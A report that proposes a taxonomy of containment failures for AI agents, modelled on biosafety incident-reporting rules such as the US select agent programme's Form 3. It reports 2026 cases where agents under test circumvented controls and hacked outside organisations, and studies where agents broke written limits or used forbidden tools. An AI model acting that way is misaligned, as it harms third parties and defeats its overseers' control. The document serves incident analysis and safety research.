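# A taxonomy of containment failures for AI agents, informed by biosafety

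## What containment means for AI agents and for pathogens

Containment is the practice of keeping something dangerous, or possibly dangerous, within set boundaries. Microbiologists have worked with the idea for decades, and their rules distinguish an exposure from a release and a loss from a theft. AI developers adopted the term more recently for the measures that keep a model, and the software acting on its output, away from systems they aren't authorised to access. In 2026 those measures failed publicly several times, and the organisations involved had no shared way to classify the failures. A taxonomy of containment failures tries to provide one by defining categories precisely enough that two people will classify the same event the same way.

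### Agents, weights and sandboxes

A language model by itself only produces text. It becomes an AI agent when a developer connects it to tools so it can act over many steps towards a goal. The model writes a command, a surrounding program runs it and returns the result as text, and the model uses that result to write its next command. The tools OpenAI lists in its August 2026 technical report include a command line, the Python programming language, a web browser and a package installer, which downloads ready-made software.

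An AI agent runs on a model, which is essentially a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters, produced by training. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough suitable hardware can run the model without the developer's help or permission. The weights are normally stored on the servers that compute the model's output, while the agent's commands run on another machine. An agent can therefore act on a distant company's systems without its weights moving, and a thief can copy the weights when no agent is running.

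An AI agent's commands usually run in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that should keep the agent's actions from reaching other systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes sandboxes as isolated virtual computers in the cloud that limit what code a model can run and what it can affect outside them. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) contrasts this software isolation with the air gap common in nuclear plants, where engineers physically disconnect a system from the internet. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who has audited security in both settings, told Booth that sandboxes are "notoriously insecure" and that an environment connected to a download service was never truly sealed.

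That connection is a case of outbound network access, the ability of a program inside the sandbox to open a connection to something outside it. Operators can grant different degrees of access. In OpenAI's research environment, some workloads had no internet access, some could install packages from an internal mirror instead of contacting public package libraries directly, and others could read web content through a cache with centrally enforced rules. OpenAI controlled this network boundary separately from the sandbox, and a tester may set the two differently. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, used virtual machines to isolate agents from its own infrastructure but deliberately left the open internet available, as its *Incident Report* (2026) explains. An agent with open internet access can reach a large part of the world's computers without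 leaving its sandbox.

How much an agent can do once it reaches a system depends largely on credentials, which are the passwords, keys and tokens that establish who is asking and what they may do. Agents need some of these for ordinary work, and OpenAI gave its agents a shared credential for the package service. But a system generally checks the credential and can't check how the holder got it. An agent that finds a stranger's key on a public web page may be able to use that person's account without defeating any barrier.

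The sanctioned scope of a run is the set of systems, data and actions that the operator has approved for it. The sandbox, network rules and credentials enforce this scope imperfectly, because each can permit more than the operator intended. A containment failure is an event in which an agent, or the model behind it, produces an effect outside the sanctioned scope.

### Why testers switch safeguards off

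Companies usually release models with additional protections that are separate from sandboxes. Training teaches the model to refuse certain requests, and separate filters called classifiers block some of what the training misses. Testers often remove these filters when they measure hacking ability. In its first account of its July incident, OpenAI (2026) explained that it runs such tests without the production classifiers to estimate a model's maximal capability. This is reasonable, because a filter that stops a model from attempting an attack also hides whether the attack would have worked, and the developer needs to know that before deciding how strong the released product's safeguards should be. AISI also allows internet access because a capable human attacker would have it.

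The practice gives very capable models, with fewer restraints than usual, tasks that consist of breaking into systems, which leaves much of the protection to the sandbox and the network rules. AISI admits that it had judged the risk of open internet access acceptable for earlier generations of models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. AISI now says that good containment should hold even if the model tests the boundaries.

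### Barriers and levels in the laboratory

Laboratories have a longer record with this problem. WHO's *Laboratory biosafety manual, fourth edition* (2020), the World Health Organization's guide for laboratories, defines containment as the combination of physical design and working practices that protects staff, their immediate surroundings and the community from exposure to biological agents. ("Agent" is the standard biosafety word for a pathogen or toxin. That AI developers use the same word for something else is a coincidence.)

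Physical containment comes in layers. The University of North Carolina's (UNC) *Biological Safety Manual* describes a primary barrier as one directly at the hazard. This is usually a biological safety cabinet, an enclosed, ventilated workspace in which controlled airflow separates the work from the room and a fine filter cleans the exhaust air. A sealed centrifuge cup does the same job on a smaller scale. The secondary barrier is the building, including its ventilation, airlocks, anterooms and waste water treatment. *Principles of Biosafety*, a chapter from an older edition of the US biosafety manual, distinguishes the two by whom they protect. Primary containment protects the staff and the immediate laboratory, while secondary containment protects the world outside. Whether a barrier is primary depends on its position rather than the type of equipment. UNC notes that gloves and respirators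 can become the primary barrier in fieldwork, where a cabinet may be impossible, and that the building takes that role in laboratories for large, loose-housed animals.

For an AI agent, the nearest counterpart of the cabinet is the sandbox, and the nearest counterpart of the building is the network boundary around it. This pairing is a proposal, and neither field's rules recognize it. It is also inexact. A virus does harm outside the laboratory only if some of it physically gets out, whereas an agent can do harm by sending commands while the model stays where it is, so "escape" is often a misleading description. A virus also doesn't search for an exit, but AISI reports that in its own case the agent, given a difficult objective, kept looking for a way through. The two fields are more alike in the human causes of failures. WHO cites a review in which human factors, rather than malfunctioning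 equipment, caused most recent laboratory infections, and according to The News, Meta traced its 2026 incident to a misconfiguration by an outside testing company.

US laboratories combine barriers, equipment and working practices into four biosafety levels, BSL-1 to BSL-4. The levels come from *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition*, a manual that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) first issued in 1984 and now publishes with the National Institutes of Health. The manual is advisory, although some people use it as regulation. Each level includes the requirements of the one below and adds to them, according to the *Summary of Changes to the Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories* (2021) from ABSA International, the professional association for biosafety.

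| Level | Pathogens it suits | Typical requirements |
|---|---|---|
| BSL-1 | Well-understood ones that do not consistently cause disease in healthy adults | Gloves, hand-washing, a safety manual, decontamination of surfaces and waste |
| BSL-2 | Ones associated with human disease that pose a moderate risk | Limited access, an occupational health programme, a cabinet for any step that may splash or create an aerosol |
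| BSL-3 | Ones that may cause serious or lethal disease through inhalation | A cabinet for all procedures with infectious material, two consecutive self-closing doors, air that flows into the room |
| BSL-4 | Dangerous and exotic ones, frequently fatal, with no vaccine or treatment | Air-supplied full-body suits or sealed cabinets, airlocks, a sealed inner shell, a shower on the way out |

The level in the table depends on the work as well as the germ, and biosafety writers have spent years correcting the belief that it is a property of the germ. A pathogen is a hazard, something with the potential to cause harm. Risk is the likelihood of an incident combined with the severity of its consequences, and it depends on what people do with the hazard. In WHO's example, a vial of blood containing Ebola virus poses no risk to the staff until they come into contact with the blood. Earlier editions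 of the WHO manual classified pathogens into risk groups and laboratories into levels, and WHO acknowledges in the current foreword that this led readers to think a pathogen's risk group directly determined the laboratory level. UNC also says that a pathogen in Risk Group 3 does not automatically require a BSL-3 laboratory, because the procedure matters too. Lab Manager, a trade magazine, calls the sentence "We work with a Level 3 organism" a category error and usually a sign that someone has skipped the risk assessment.

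The distinction applies easily to AI. A model's capabilities are the hazard, and the sandbox, the network rules and the protection around the weights are the containment. A reader needs to know about both to judge the risk, so an incident record that gives only the model's name or only the test configuration is incomplete.

### What AI policy borrowed, and what it left

The first thing AI companies borrowed from biosafety was its system of levels. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) introduced AI Safety Levels (ASLs), "modeled loosely" on the biosafety levels. ASL-1 covers systems that clearly pose no risk of catastrophe, such as a program that only plays chess. Anthropic placed its own models of the time at ASL-2. ASL-3 covers models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse or that show low-level autonomous capabilities. Higher levels require stricter measures,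 and Anthropic committed to pause scaling if its safety procedures fell behind.

Anthropic pointed out a weakness in the analogy, which is that the highest biosafety levels deal with pathogens that exist, while the higher ASLs concern systems that nobody had yet built. The ASLs also repeated the old confusion between hazard and containment. According to a footnote, "ASL-3" primarily means a set of safety measures, but people may also speak of an "ASL-3 model", which is very close to the phrase that Lab Manager objects to. Later versions separated the two. The October 2024 version uses capability thresholds to trigger upgrades in safeguards, according to AGORA's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy*, an entry in a database of AI governance documents. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) defines its ASL Standards as technical and operational measures.

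The 2023 policy also used the word "containment", and used it broadly. Its "containment risks" arise from merely possessing a powerful model, such as theft by a malicious actor or the model's autonomous escape during internal use. Laboratories distinguish biosafety, which deals with unintentional release, from biosecurity, which deals with theft, loss and deliberate misuse, though UNC adds that a successful containment strategy needs both. The containment measures Anthropic listed for ASL-3 leaned towards biosecurity: protecting the weights from theft, compartmentalizing sensitive training techniques, and testing for signs of the next level.

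*Catching bugs* (Anderson-Samways and Acharya, 2023), a study for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, examines the Federal Select Agent Program, which regulates US laboratories that hold any of a list of dangerous pathogens and toxins. A laboratory must register, pass background checks and submit to inspections, some of them unannounced. About 300 entities were registered in 2016, and by then the programme had suspended or revoked the permission of roughly ten. The study describes the programme as a good precedent for licensing risky AI research before any product exists. It is less favourable about the programme's reliance on a fixed list, which cannot include a pathogen that no one has engineered yet, and it recommends that AI rules combine checklists with case-by-case risk assessment. Other commentators have suggested AI equivalents of the US biosafety manual's risk-based levels,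 repeated risk assessments and summary statements on individual pathogens.

All of this concerns what should happen before work begins, or how an inspector should supervise it. Writers on AI have borrowed much less from biosafety about what to call an event once something has gone wrong. *Catching bugs* treats the loss or release of a pathogen as a reason for an investigation, but its lessons for AI do not include a scheme for sorting incidents. Laboratory rules do contain such schemes, with legal definitions of release and exposure.

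The gap became obvious in the summer of 2026, when AI developers and others described a series of incidents in different terms. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic then reviewed its own evaluations and found that Claude models had hacked three organisations. Fortune (2026) reported this finding and Meta's confirmation of an incident during testing by the company Irregular. AISI published its own case in August. Google had known of similar cases since July but thought they did not warrant disclosure, and it made them public only in September, after a newspaper enquired (Willison, 2026). OpenAI wrote that its models had circumvented controls. AISI stressed that no model had escaped its sandbox, and Irregular denied any "sandbox escape" in the Meta case. Blunt Rochester (2026), a US senator, wrote to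 Meta about the same event, calling it an autonomous attack and questioning the company's "sandboxing and containment architecture". These statements could all be true, because a model with open internet access can attack a stranger's computer without escaping its sandbox.

Four kinds of failure are enough to distinguish these cases and to cover worse ones. In sandbox circumvention, an agent gets past the barrier around its environment or through a gap in it. In outside resource use, an agent uses accounts, credentials, computing power or services beyond its sanctioned scope, whether or not it crossed a barrier to reach them. In weight exfiltration, a person or the model itself copies the model's parameters out of the environment authorised to hold them. In self-propagation, an agent starts more running copies of itself without authorisation, and those copies can do the same.

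## How biosafety rules classify laboratory incidents

US laboratories have had to sort incidents into legal categories for more than twenty years. The most detailed scheme belongs to the Federal Select Agent Program, which CDC runs with the Department of Agriculture's Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS). Its list of "select agents" includes Ebola virus, the anthrax bacterium, ricin and foot-and-mouth disease virus. According to the program's annual report for 2024, 230 organisations were registered at the end of that year and 8,902 people had approval to handle the listed material.

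### Theft, loss and release

The programme classifies incidents as theft, loss or release. Theft is the unauthorised taking of a select agent, and loss is a failure to account for one. A release is either an escape past the primary barrier or any event that causes an occupational exposure. The regulations define an occupational exposure as reasonably anticipated contact with the agent during someone's work, whether through the skin, the eyes, a mucous membrane, a puncture or the air. A laboratory therefore has a release to report if a technician pricks a finger with a contaminated needle, even if the technician never becomes infected.

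In guidance from 2010, the programme went further and counted as a release any incident that led to medical surveillance or preventive treatment after a possible exposure. This test is practical because a laboratory knows on the first day whether it has sent someone to the clinic, but may not know for weeks whether that person is infected. But the count then depends partly on medical caution, so a laboratory that gives antibiotics freely will report more releases than one that waits for symptoms.

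The legal sense of "release" is therefore wider than the ordinary one. It includes a needlestick inside a safety cabinet, even if nothing leaves the cabinet, and a spill on the floor of an empty room, even if nobody touches it. In 2024 the programme received 273 reports of releases and agreed with the laboratories that 42 carried minimal or no risk of occupational exposure.

The duty to report begins when someone discovers the event. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Notification of theft, loss, or release* (2005), anyone who discovers a theft or loss must immediately notify CDC or APHIS and the appropriate law enforcement agencies, even if the material has since been recovered. For a release, the notice goes only to CDC or APHIS and includes the agent and estimated quantity, the time and duration of the release, where the agent went, how many people may have been exposed, the laboratory's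 response and the remaining hazard. The laboratory must follow up with a completed form within seven calendar days, so it has to report well before a thorough investigation could finish.

Unregistered laboratories have the same duty to report releases. A hospital may culture a patient's sample on an open bench and learn only later that it contained a select agent. The hospital must then report a release, possibly days after the exposure.

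### Form 3, question by question

Laboratories report all three categories on one form, the Federal Select Agent Program's *Report of a Release/Loss/Theft of a Select Agent or Toxin*, usually called Form 3. Registered laboratories file it online, according to the programme's *APHIS/CDC Form 3* page. The first part identifies the laboratory. The second records when and where the incident happened, the agent and strain, the quantity, the category, the biosafety level and a severity grade of negligible, low, moderate or high. The block-by-block instructions, *Report of a Release/Loss/Theft (APHIS/CDC Form 3)*, give no criteria for the four grades, so two laboratories could easily grade the same spill differently.

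A laboratory reporting a release then answers a series of questions in this order:

1. What happened? The options include a bite, a spill, a needlestick, a failure of protective equipment, work on an open bench, and an inactivation failure, which means that a treatment meant to kill the pathogen did not work.
2. Did the agent get outside the containment barriers? If so, the laboratory marks whether it passed the primary barrier, the secondary barrier or every barrier of the facility, and whether the release threatened public health, animals or plants.
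3. What protective equipment were people wearing, and how many of them wore it?
4. Did the release cause potential exposures? The laboratory gives the number of people, animals or plants, and how many of the people were laboratory staff.
5. Did it cause an infection in a worker, or an outbreak in agriculture or the environment? The possible answers are yes, no and "not currently known".
6. What medical surveillance or treatment did people receive?
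7. Has the laboratory begun an investigation, what root causes has it found, and what has it changed?

The Federal Select Agent Program added the question about a public threat in a 2024 revision of the form, according to its *2024 SA Grams* (2024), a collection of notices to laboratories.

Asking about barriers, exposure and infection separately lets a laboratory describe a mixed event accurately. For the needlestick in the cabinet, it can answer "no" on barriers and "yes" on exposure, and for the spill in the empty room, the reverse. The infection question needs its third answer because a laboratory filing within a week would otherwise have to guess, or leave a blank that a later reader might take for "no".

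For a loss, the laboratory states whether it made a record-keeping error, discarded the sample or lost it in transit, how long the material was missing, and when it last checked its inventory. For a theft, it states whether there was forced entry, help from an insider or unauthorised access. In both cases it must also report whether there was a potential exposure, and if there was, or if it doesn't know, it completes the release questions too. The form can therefore record one incident under two categories, so a vial that broke while being stolen would count as both a theft and a release.

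### The same incident under other rules

A university laboratory that alters a virus's genes often reports to a second US body, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which is the main public funder of biomedical research. NIH has guidelines for work with recombinant or synthetic nucleic acids, which are genetic material that scientists have recombined or made artificially. The reporting deadline depends partly on the containment level. According to NIH's *Draft Policy Table of Changes* (2026), the current rules give institutions thirty days to report significant problems, violations, and research-related accidents and illnesses, but require them to notify NIH immediately of an overt exposure at BSL-2. At BSL-3 and BSL-4, institutions must also immediately report a potential exposure, such as a suspected inhalation, which might not require an urgent report at BSL-2.

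Institutions have to write their own procedures to meet both regulators' requirements. The University of Georgia Office of Biosafety's *Biohazardous Laboratory Incident/Accident Response and Reporting Protocol* routes accidents covered by the NIH guidelines through the university's biosafety committee, and select agent incidents through a designated official who files Form 3. The university's own definition of an incident also includes any potential system failure that *could* release a BSL-2 organism from primary containment. The select agent rule has no such clause, so some events that the university records as incidents will never reach the federal programme.

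Canada separates categories of incident that the US select agent rules combine. Under its Human Pathogens and Toxins Act, a licence holder must inform the government without delay of an inadvertent release from the facility. A separate duty applies when an incident has caused, or may have caused, disease in someone. The national surveillance system that grew out of the Act counts exposure incidents and, among them, suspected and confirmed laboratory-acquired infections. In that system, a needlestick is an exposure and does not have to be classified as a release.

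The European Union's Directive 2009/41/EC, on the contained use of genetically modified micro-organisms, sets a higher threshold. It defines an accident as a significant and unintended release that could present an immediate or delayed hazard to human health or the environment, and it requires the user to inform the national authority immediately. A small splash may not be significant enough to qualify. A separate EU directive on workers' exposure to biological agents covers some of what this definition leaves out.

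WHO's laboratory manual defines "accident" differently from the EU directive. In the manual, an accident is an occurrence that causes actual harm, such as infection, injury or contamination. An incident is an occurrence that exposes staff to an agent or releases one into the environment, or could do so, whether or not it causes harm. A significant escape of a modified virus that could have made people ill, but didn't harm anyone or contaminate anything, is therefore an accident under the directive but only an incident under the manual.

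| Regime | Trigger | Deadline | Does anyone have to suffer harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US select agent rules, theft or loss | Unauthorised taking, or failure to account for the material | Immediately on discovery, form within seven days | No, and recovering the material does not cancel the duty |
| US select agent rules, release | Escape past the primary barrier, or an occupational exposure | Immediately on discovery, form within seven days | No |
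| NIH guidelines | Significant problem, violation, accident or illness | Thirty days, or immediately for overt exposures at BSL-2 and potential ones at BSL-3 and BSL-4 | No |
| Canadian Act | Inadvertent release from the facility, or an incident that has or may have caused disease | Without delay | No, possible disease is enough |
| EU contained-use directive | Significant, unintended release that could be hazardous | Immediately | No, but the release must be capable of it |
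| WHO manual (guidance) | Possible or actual exposure or release | No legal deadline | Not for an "incident", but yes for an "accident" |

Under all the binding rules, an incident can trigger duties before anyone falls ill. The rules differ mainly in how much evidence of danger is required and in whether the first test concerns the containment barrier or the person.

### Rule changes in 2025 and 2026

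The US select agent regulations have long used "theft", "loss" and "release" in their reporting rule without including them among the defined terms. CDC's proposed rule, *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins* (January 2024), would define them. A release would be any of five events: an occupational exposure, an exposure of animals or plants, a failure of containment equipment that makes a release reasonably likely, a breach of protective equipment in the presence of the agent, or a failure of safety procedures that probably put the agent outside containment. Under the fourth, a torn glove would count even without evidence that anything had touched the skin.

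The final rules of December 2024 changed the list of agents but left these definitions as a proposal. According to the Federal Select Agent Program's *Changes to the Select Agent and Toxin List* (2024), five agents came off the list on 16 January 2025, including three species of *Brucella*. These bacteria cause brucellosis, a treatable disease with flu-like symptoms that people usually catch from animals. One commenter had warned CDC that *Brucella* was the most commonly reported infection acquired in clinical laboratories, and that hospitals would probably stop reporting exposures once the rules no longer covered it. CDC agreed that a small dose can cause infection but pointed to the low death rate and the very low risk of spread between people.

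The decision is defensible as a judgement about severe public threats, but it makes the yearly figures harder to compare. In 2024, laboratories reported 1,391 identifications of select agents in samples to CDC's side of the programme, and the three species accounted for 240 of them. The number of reported exposures will probably drop from 2025 even if laboratory work becomes no safer.

*Centers for Disease Control and Prevention Proposes Enhanced Reporting* (2026), a summary by the training company Learn Laws, describes a further proposal, in a notice of 8 September 2026, to create a separate Form 6 for discoveries of select agents in places not registered to hold them. Officials count at least 100 such discoveries since 2003. Some involved samples left behind by departed staff, and others vials labelled with obsolete names. Laboratories had been reporting these discoveries on Form 3, which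 fits them badly because a forgotten vial has not been stolen or released, and nobody had noticed its loss. The comment period ended on 9 November 2026.

NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), issued in August, proposes replacing the guidelines with a policy that covers all biohazards, whether or not the work involves genetic modification. Institutions would report confirmed or potential laboratory-acquired infections, and losses of containment that could put the community at risk. The duty to report would then depend more on the possible consequences than on the room's biosafety level. A draft reporting template from NIH (2026) also lists needlesticks, splashes to the eye, failed protective equipment and failed decontamination, but under the heading of incidents that pose a significant risk to human health, so a laboratory would still have to decide whether a needlestick with a mild organism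 meets that threshold. NIH (2026) had scheduled the final policy for the autumn, and the existing guidelines apply until it takes effect.

Since June 2025, institutions under the NIH guidelines have had to publish the approved minutes of their biosafety committee meetings (University of Maine, *Biosafety*, 2025). If a committee discusses an accident, the public may now be able to read about it without waiting for national statistics.

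### What the yearly counts show

Federal law requires an annual report to Congress on the number and nature of these notifications (Federal Select Agent Program, *Notifications of Thefts, Losses, or Releases of Biological Select Agents and Toxins*, 2021). The 2019 figures come from a report that the campaign group Judicial Watch quotes in *Records Reveal Safety Lapses, Violations at US Labs*. The 2023 and 2024 figures come from the programme's own annual reports. The 2023 report records the only illness in these three years.

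| Year | Thefts reported | Losses reported | Releases reported | Illnesses from a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0 | 13 | 219 | None |
| 2023 | 0 | 8 | 215 | One worker, who infected nobody else |
| 2024 | 0 | 9 | 273 | None |

That is one illness in 707 reported releases, or about 0.14 per cent. The 2024 report separates exposures from other releases. Of the 273 releases in that report, 231 involved an occupational exposure. Laboratories provided medical monitoring or treatment to 945 people, none of whom fell ill.

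However, these US figures count illnesses rather than infections. *Biosafety and Biosecurity*, a chapter by Williams, Lewis and colleagues in a World Bank volume on pandemics, describes a Dutch case from 2022 in which waste water monitoring revealed that a laboratory worker was shedding poliovirus without symptoms. A count of illnesses would miss such a worker, so the true share of exposures that lead to infection could be higher than the US figures suggest. The Canadian system tracks this share more directly because it records infections as an outcome of exposures.

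Most release reports come from laboratories that the programme does not inspect. In 2024, these unregistered laboratories, typically hospital and diagnostic laboratories, submitted 190 of the 273 release reports, and their staff made up 876 of the 945 people who received medical follow-up. The main danger seems to come from handling a pathogen before anyone has identified it. An earlier report to Congress that Judicial Watch obtained supports this. It attributed 138 releases to work done outside a safety cabinet or similar equipment, ten to needlesticks or similar injuries, and four to escaped animals.

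Reported losses are also usually less alarming than they sound. All eight in 2023 and eight of the nine in 2024 were record-keeping problems, mostly because staff had used or destroyed a sample without updating the inventory. In the remaining case, the laboratory recovered the material. Such a low reporting threshold produces many reports of harmless incidents, but the first sign of a real theft would probably also be a missing vial.

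Comparing these numbers with older ones can mislead. The departments responsible for the programme, Health and Human Services (HHS) and Agriculture (USDA), listed 83 reports of theft, loss or release in a report to Congress covering February 2003 to the end of 2006. After investigation, they confirmed five releases and no thefts or losses. The 219 releases of 2019 are reports, while the five are confirmed events, and the 2010 guidance widened the definition in between. These totals therefore can't show whether laboratories became more or less safe.

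### Two releases on the form

The 2014 anthrax event at CDC and the 2007 foot-and-mouth release at Pirbright in England show how some of the form's questions can be answered sooner than others. The answers below are reconstructions, because neither laboratory filled in today's Form 3 and the US rules didn't apply at Pirbright.

In June 2014, scientists in a high-containment CDC laboratory in Atlanta treated anthrax bacteria with a chemical that should have killed them. They checked a sample for growth after 24 hours, saw none, and passed the material to colleagues in lower-containment laboratories, who handled it with less protection because they believed the bacteria were dead. On 13 June a scientist noticed growth on a plate that had stayed in the incubator. CDC had to assume that live anthrax had been on open benches for a week. It initially identified about 75 staff as potentially exposed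 and offered them antibiotics and vaccine. By July, after further tests, CDC considered it very unlikely that anyone had inhaled live bacteria, and no one fell ill.

At Pirbright, the outbreak was discovered before the suspected leak. On 3 August 2007 the British government confirmed foot-and-mouth disease in cattle on a farm a few kilometres from a site where a government-funded institute and a vaccine company both worked with the virus. The strain matched one in use at the site and was not circulating in animals elsewhere. Investigators concluded that partly treated waste water had most likely carried live virus into the site's shared drains and leaked from defective pipes before final treatment, and that vehicles had then most likely carried contaminated mud off the site. Williams and colleagues put the economic cost at £47 million.

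| Question on the current form | CDC anthrax, 2014 | Pirbright, 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| What happened? | Inactivation failure, known on 13 June | Equipment failure, known only after investigators examined the drains |
| Outside the barriers? | Yes, as a precaution, from 13 June | Yes, outside all of them, once the strain pointed to the site |
| Threat to the public, animals or plants? | No public threat apparent | Yes, to animals, from 3 August |
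| Potential exposures? | About 75 staff on the first count | Cattle on nearby farms |
| Infection or outbreak? | "Not currently known" in June, "no" later | Yes, and this was the first answer available |

In the anthrax incident, the seven-day deadline would have fallen on 20 June, too early for anyone to truthfully rule out infection on the form. Anthrax spores can lie dormant in the lungs, so doctors normally prescribe antibiotics for 60 days after a possible inhalation. A rule that counted only infections would have left the event out of the record, even though dozens of people needed treatment and a safety procedure had clearly failed.

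A system that watched only for exposed workers would have missed the foot-and-mouth release at Pirbright, because no laboratory accident alerted anyone and the first sign came from a farmer's cattle. The drain is also hard to classify as a primary or secondary barrier, because it ran between two treatment stages and the virus inside it had left the laboratory but was still supposed to be contained. Form 3 has space for only one reporting entity, but more than one organisation at Pirbright depended on the same pipe, much as an AI developer and an outside testing company may share a test environment. A rule that whoever discovers a release must report it avoids some of the confusion, but it doesn't settle who should have been checking the pipe.

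### What goes unreported

The US programme is unusually thorough, but it covers only listed agents. Evidence from outside the programme is poor. *Documenting and reporting laboratory safety and security breaches*, part of a study by the London policy institute Chatham House, finds that there is too little information, and that its quality is inadequate, even in well-resourced countries. Laboratories may have to record accidents in their own ledgers or computer systems, but often nobody reports them to a national body or shares them with other laboratories. Even when reporting is part of a laboratory's safety strategy, it may lack the funding it needs to work.

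Part of the problem is that workers keep quiet because they expect reprisals, according to Chatham House. It also describes senior managers who contribute to accidents by ignoring concerns about working practices. Governments are reluctant to report incidents too, because no country wants to appear on a list of places where laboratory leaks start outbreaks. The University of Georgia's protocol promises that staff can report without fear of reprisal. That is the right promise, but a written policy is weak evidence of how a supervisor will react.

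Williams and colleagues argue that these pressures skew the surviving evidence towards events of intermediate severity. An exposure that infects nobody may pass unnoticed, and a major outbreak leads to a dispute in which those responsible have strong reasons to hide their part. More open countries also look less safe than they are, because more of their accidents become known. Williams and colleagues conclude that the record dramatically undercounts accidents.

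Differences in definition make the remaining data hard to combine. The few attempts to compile laboratory infections have used different criteria for inclusion, and researchers also disagree about whether several releases from one source on a single day count as one event or many. One historical estimate that Williams and colleagues cite is 1.73 accidental or deliberate exposures to a pathogen per year, while the US programme alone recorded 231 releases with an occupational exposure in 2024. Both numbers can be correct, because the first comes from a historical list of notable events and the second from a legal duty to report every needlestick. But they differ by a factor of more than a hundred, so quoting either as "the rate of laboratory exposures" would be misleading.

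Chatham House recommends national systems that record root causes and near misses as well as accidents, and says that governments must first decide what counts as a reportable incident. It cautions that rules may achieve little if nobody enforces them or they miss the actual problem, so it doesn't call for tighter regulation across the board. The select agent programme partly supports that caution. Its definitions, deadlines and form produce hundreds of usable reports a year, but officials learned of at least 100 stores of listed material only because someone found them by chance.

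## Deciding whether an event is a containment failure and which kind

When laboratories file reports under the select agent rules, staff answer factual questions, and much of the classification follows from the answers. Five questions can be used the same way for AI agents. Arguments about AI incidents often start instead with the label, usually with whether the incident was an "escape". The order of the questions is a proposal, but most of the definitions behind them come from papers published in 2026, some of which contradict each other.

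1. What was the sanctioned scope, and did a technical barrier enforce it or only an instruction?
2. Did the agent, or a person after the weights, attempt something outside that scope?
3. Did the attempt have an effect there?
4. What crossed: actions, credentials, weights or running copies?
5. Does the effect persist?

If the answer to the second or third question is no, the event isn't a containment failure, though a blocked attempt is still recorded as a near miss. The fourth answer gives the kind of failure, and the fifth shows whether the event is over. The second question mentions a person because someone can steal a model's weights while the agent does nothing.

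### What the operator approved

An investigator who writes down the sanctioned scope before reading the agent's log is less likely to mistake successful connections for permitted ones. Raftari (2026), in *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance*, compares the OpenAI, Anthropic and Google incidents and points out that a working network connection does not show whether the agent was authorised to use it. A written limit, in turn, does not restrain a program until someone translates it into permissions, routes and identities.

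In the Anthropic cases, the prompt described an offline simulation, but the test environment had a live internet connection. Google said its Gemini model believed the websites it entered were part of its test, and in one instance the fictional target shared a name with a real company. These mistakes help explain what happened, but they don't change the scope, which depends on what the operator approved. Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, likewise counts any action aimed outside the sanctioned set as an out-of-scope attempt, whatever the intent.

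Some limits go unstated. *ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) notes that nobody tells a coding agent not to delete the company's live database. If the instructions don't mention a stranger's system, a reasonable default is to treat it as out of scope unless someone with authority over it has agreed to the test.

Caldwell and colleagues tested eight models on 30 web-security tasks in which a written instruction is the only limit and an agent can finish only by breaking it. In one, the agent logs into a helpdesk as an ordinary analyst and checks whether that account can read a restricted ticket. It may request the ticket but must not change who owns it. No technical control stops it from using an internal web address to take over the ticket and read it. Across all the tasks, agents broke the written rule in an estimated 13 to 66 per cent of runs, depending on the model. The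 rates should be lower in ordinary work, because these tasks offer no permitted route to the goal.

An instruction can also disappear from the agent's view partway through a run. Long tasks produce more text than a model can hold, so the surrounding software replaces the older part with a summary, which may omit the prohibitions. *The Missing Boundary* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with five models in simulated workplaces. When the summary omitted the limits and a forbidden tool was available, agents used it in 55 per cent of runs. The rate was 62 per cent in ten further kinds of work, and it fell to zero when the researchers restored the limits. But even with the limits in full view, agents in the main experiment still took the forbidden action in about 9 per cent of the runs that offered it, according to the figures Bouke gives.

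The operator's policy did not change during that experiment, so all these actions were out of scope. A record should therefore state what the operator approved and, separately, whether the instruction was still in the agent's context.

The first answer also narrows the fourth. An agent that ignores an instruction when no barrier is in place hasn't circumvented a sandbox, but passing through a gap the operator left in an intended barrier does count as circumvention. Raftari separates OpenAI's agents, which defeated an intended boundary, from the Anthropic and Google agents, which found internet access that a misconfiguration had left open. Both belong in the same category here, but the record should show whether the agent defeated the barrier or used an existing gap.

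### Attempts, effects and harm

Ying et al. and Caldwell et al. classify blocked attempts differently. Ying et al. say an agent loses control only if it takes an action outside the authorised set, the action changes something observable in the outside world, and no safeguard interrupts the change. If an agent tries a forbidden action, is blocked and reports the block, they consider the outcome safe. Caldwell et al. count the request itself as a violation, even if the target returns an error, and exclude only reasoning that leads to no external action.

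A third threshold requires harm. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) uses the OECD's definitions, under which an AI incident is an event that leads to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of certain legal rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. An event that could plausibly lead to one of these is an AI hazard.

The helpdesk case shows how far the answers diverge.

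| What the agent does | Caldwell and colleagues | Ying and colleagues | OECD definitions | Classification proposed here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Considers taking over the ticket but sends nothing | No violation | No loss of control | Normally neither | No attempt |
| Sends the request, and the server refuses | Violation | No loss of control | Hazard, if harm was plausible | Blocked attempt, a near miss |
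| Sends the request, the server complies, and nobody suffers harm | Violation | Loss of control | Hazard, if harm was plausible | Containment failure |
| The same, and the change causes one of the listed harms | Violation | Loss of control | Incident | Containment failure |

If an event counts as a containment failure only when it has an effect, operators aren't penalised for having a barrier that works and logging what it stops. Blocked attempts should be counted separately, because otherwise an agent that is stopped a hundred times and one that never tries would both show zero failures.

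The number of violations researchers find can depend on how they look for them. Caldwell and colleagues first checked automatically whether the agent had handed in a code hidden behind the forbidden boundary. This check proved violations in 4.4 to 32.2 per cent of runs, depending on the model. A second AI system then read the logs of the remaining runs and found another 331 violations. Some of these had taken effect without the agent handing in the code, so the additional violations were not all blocked attempts.

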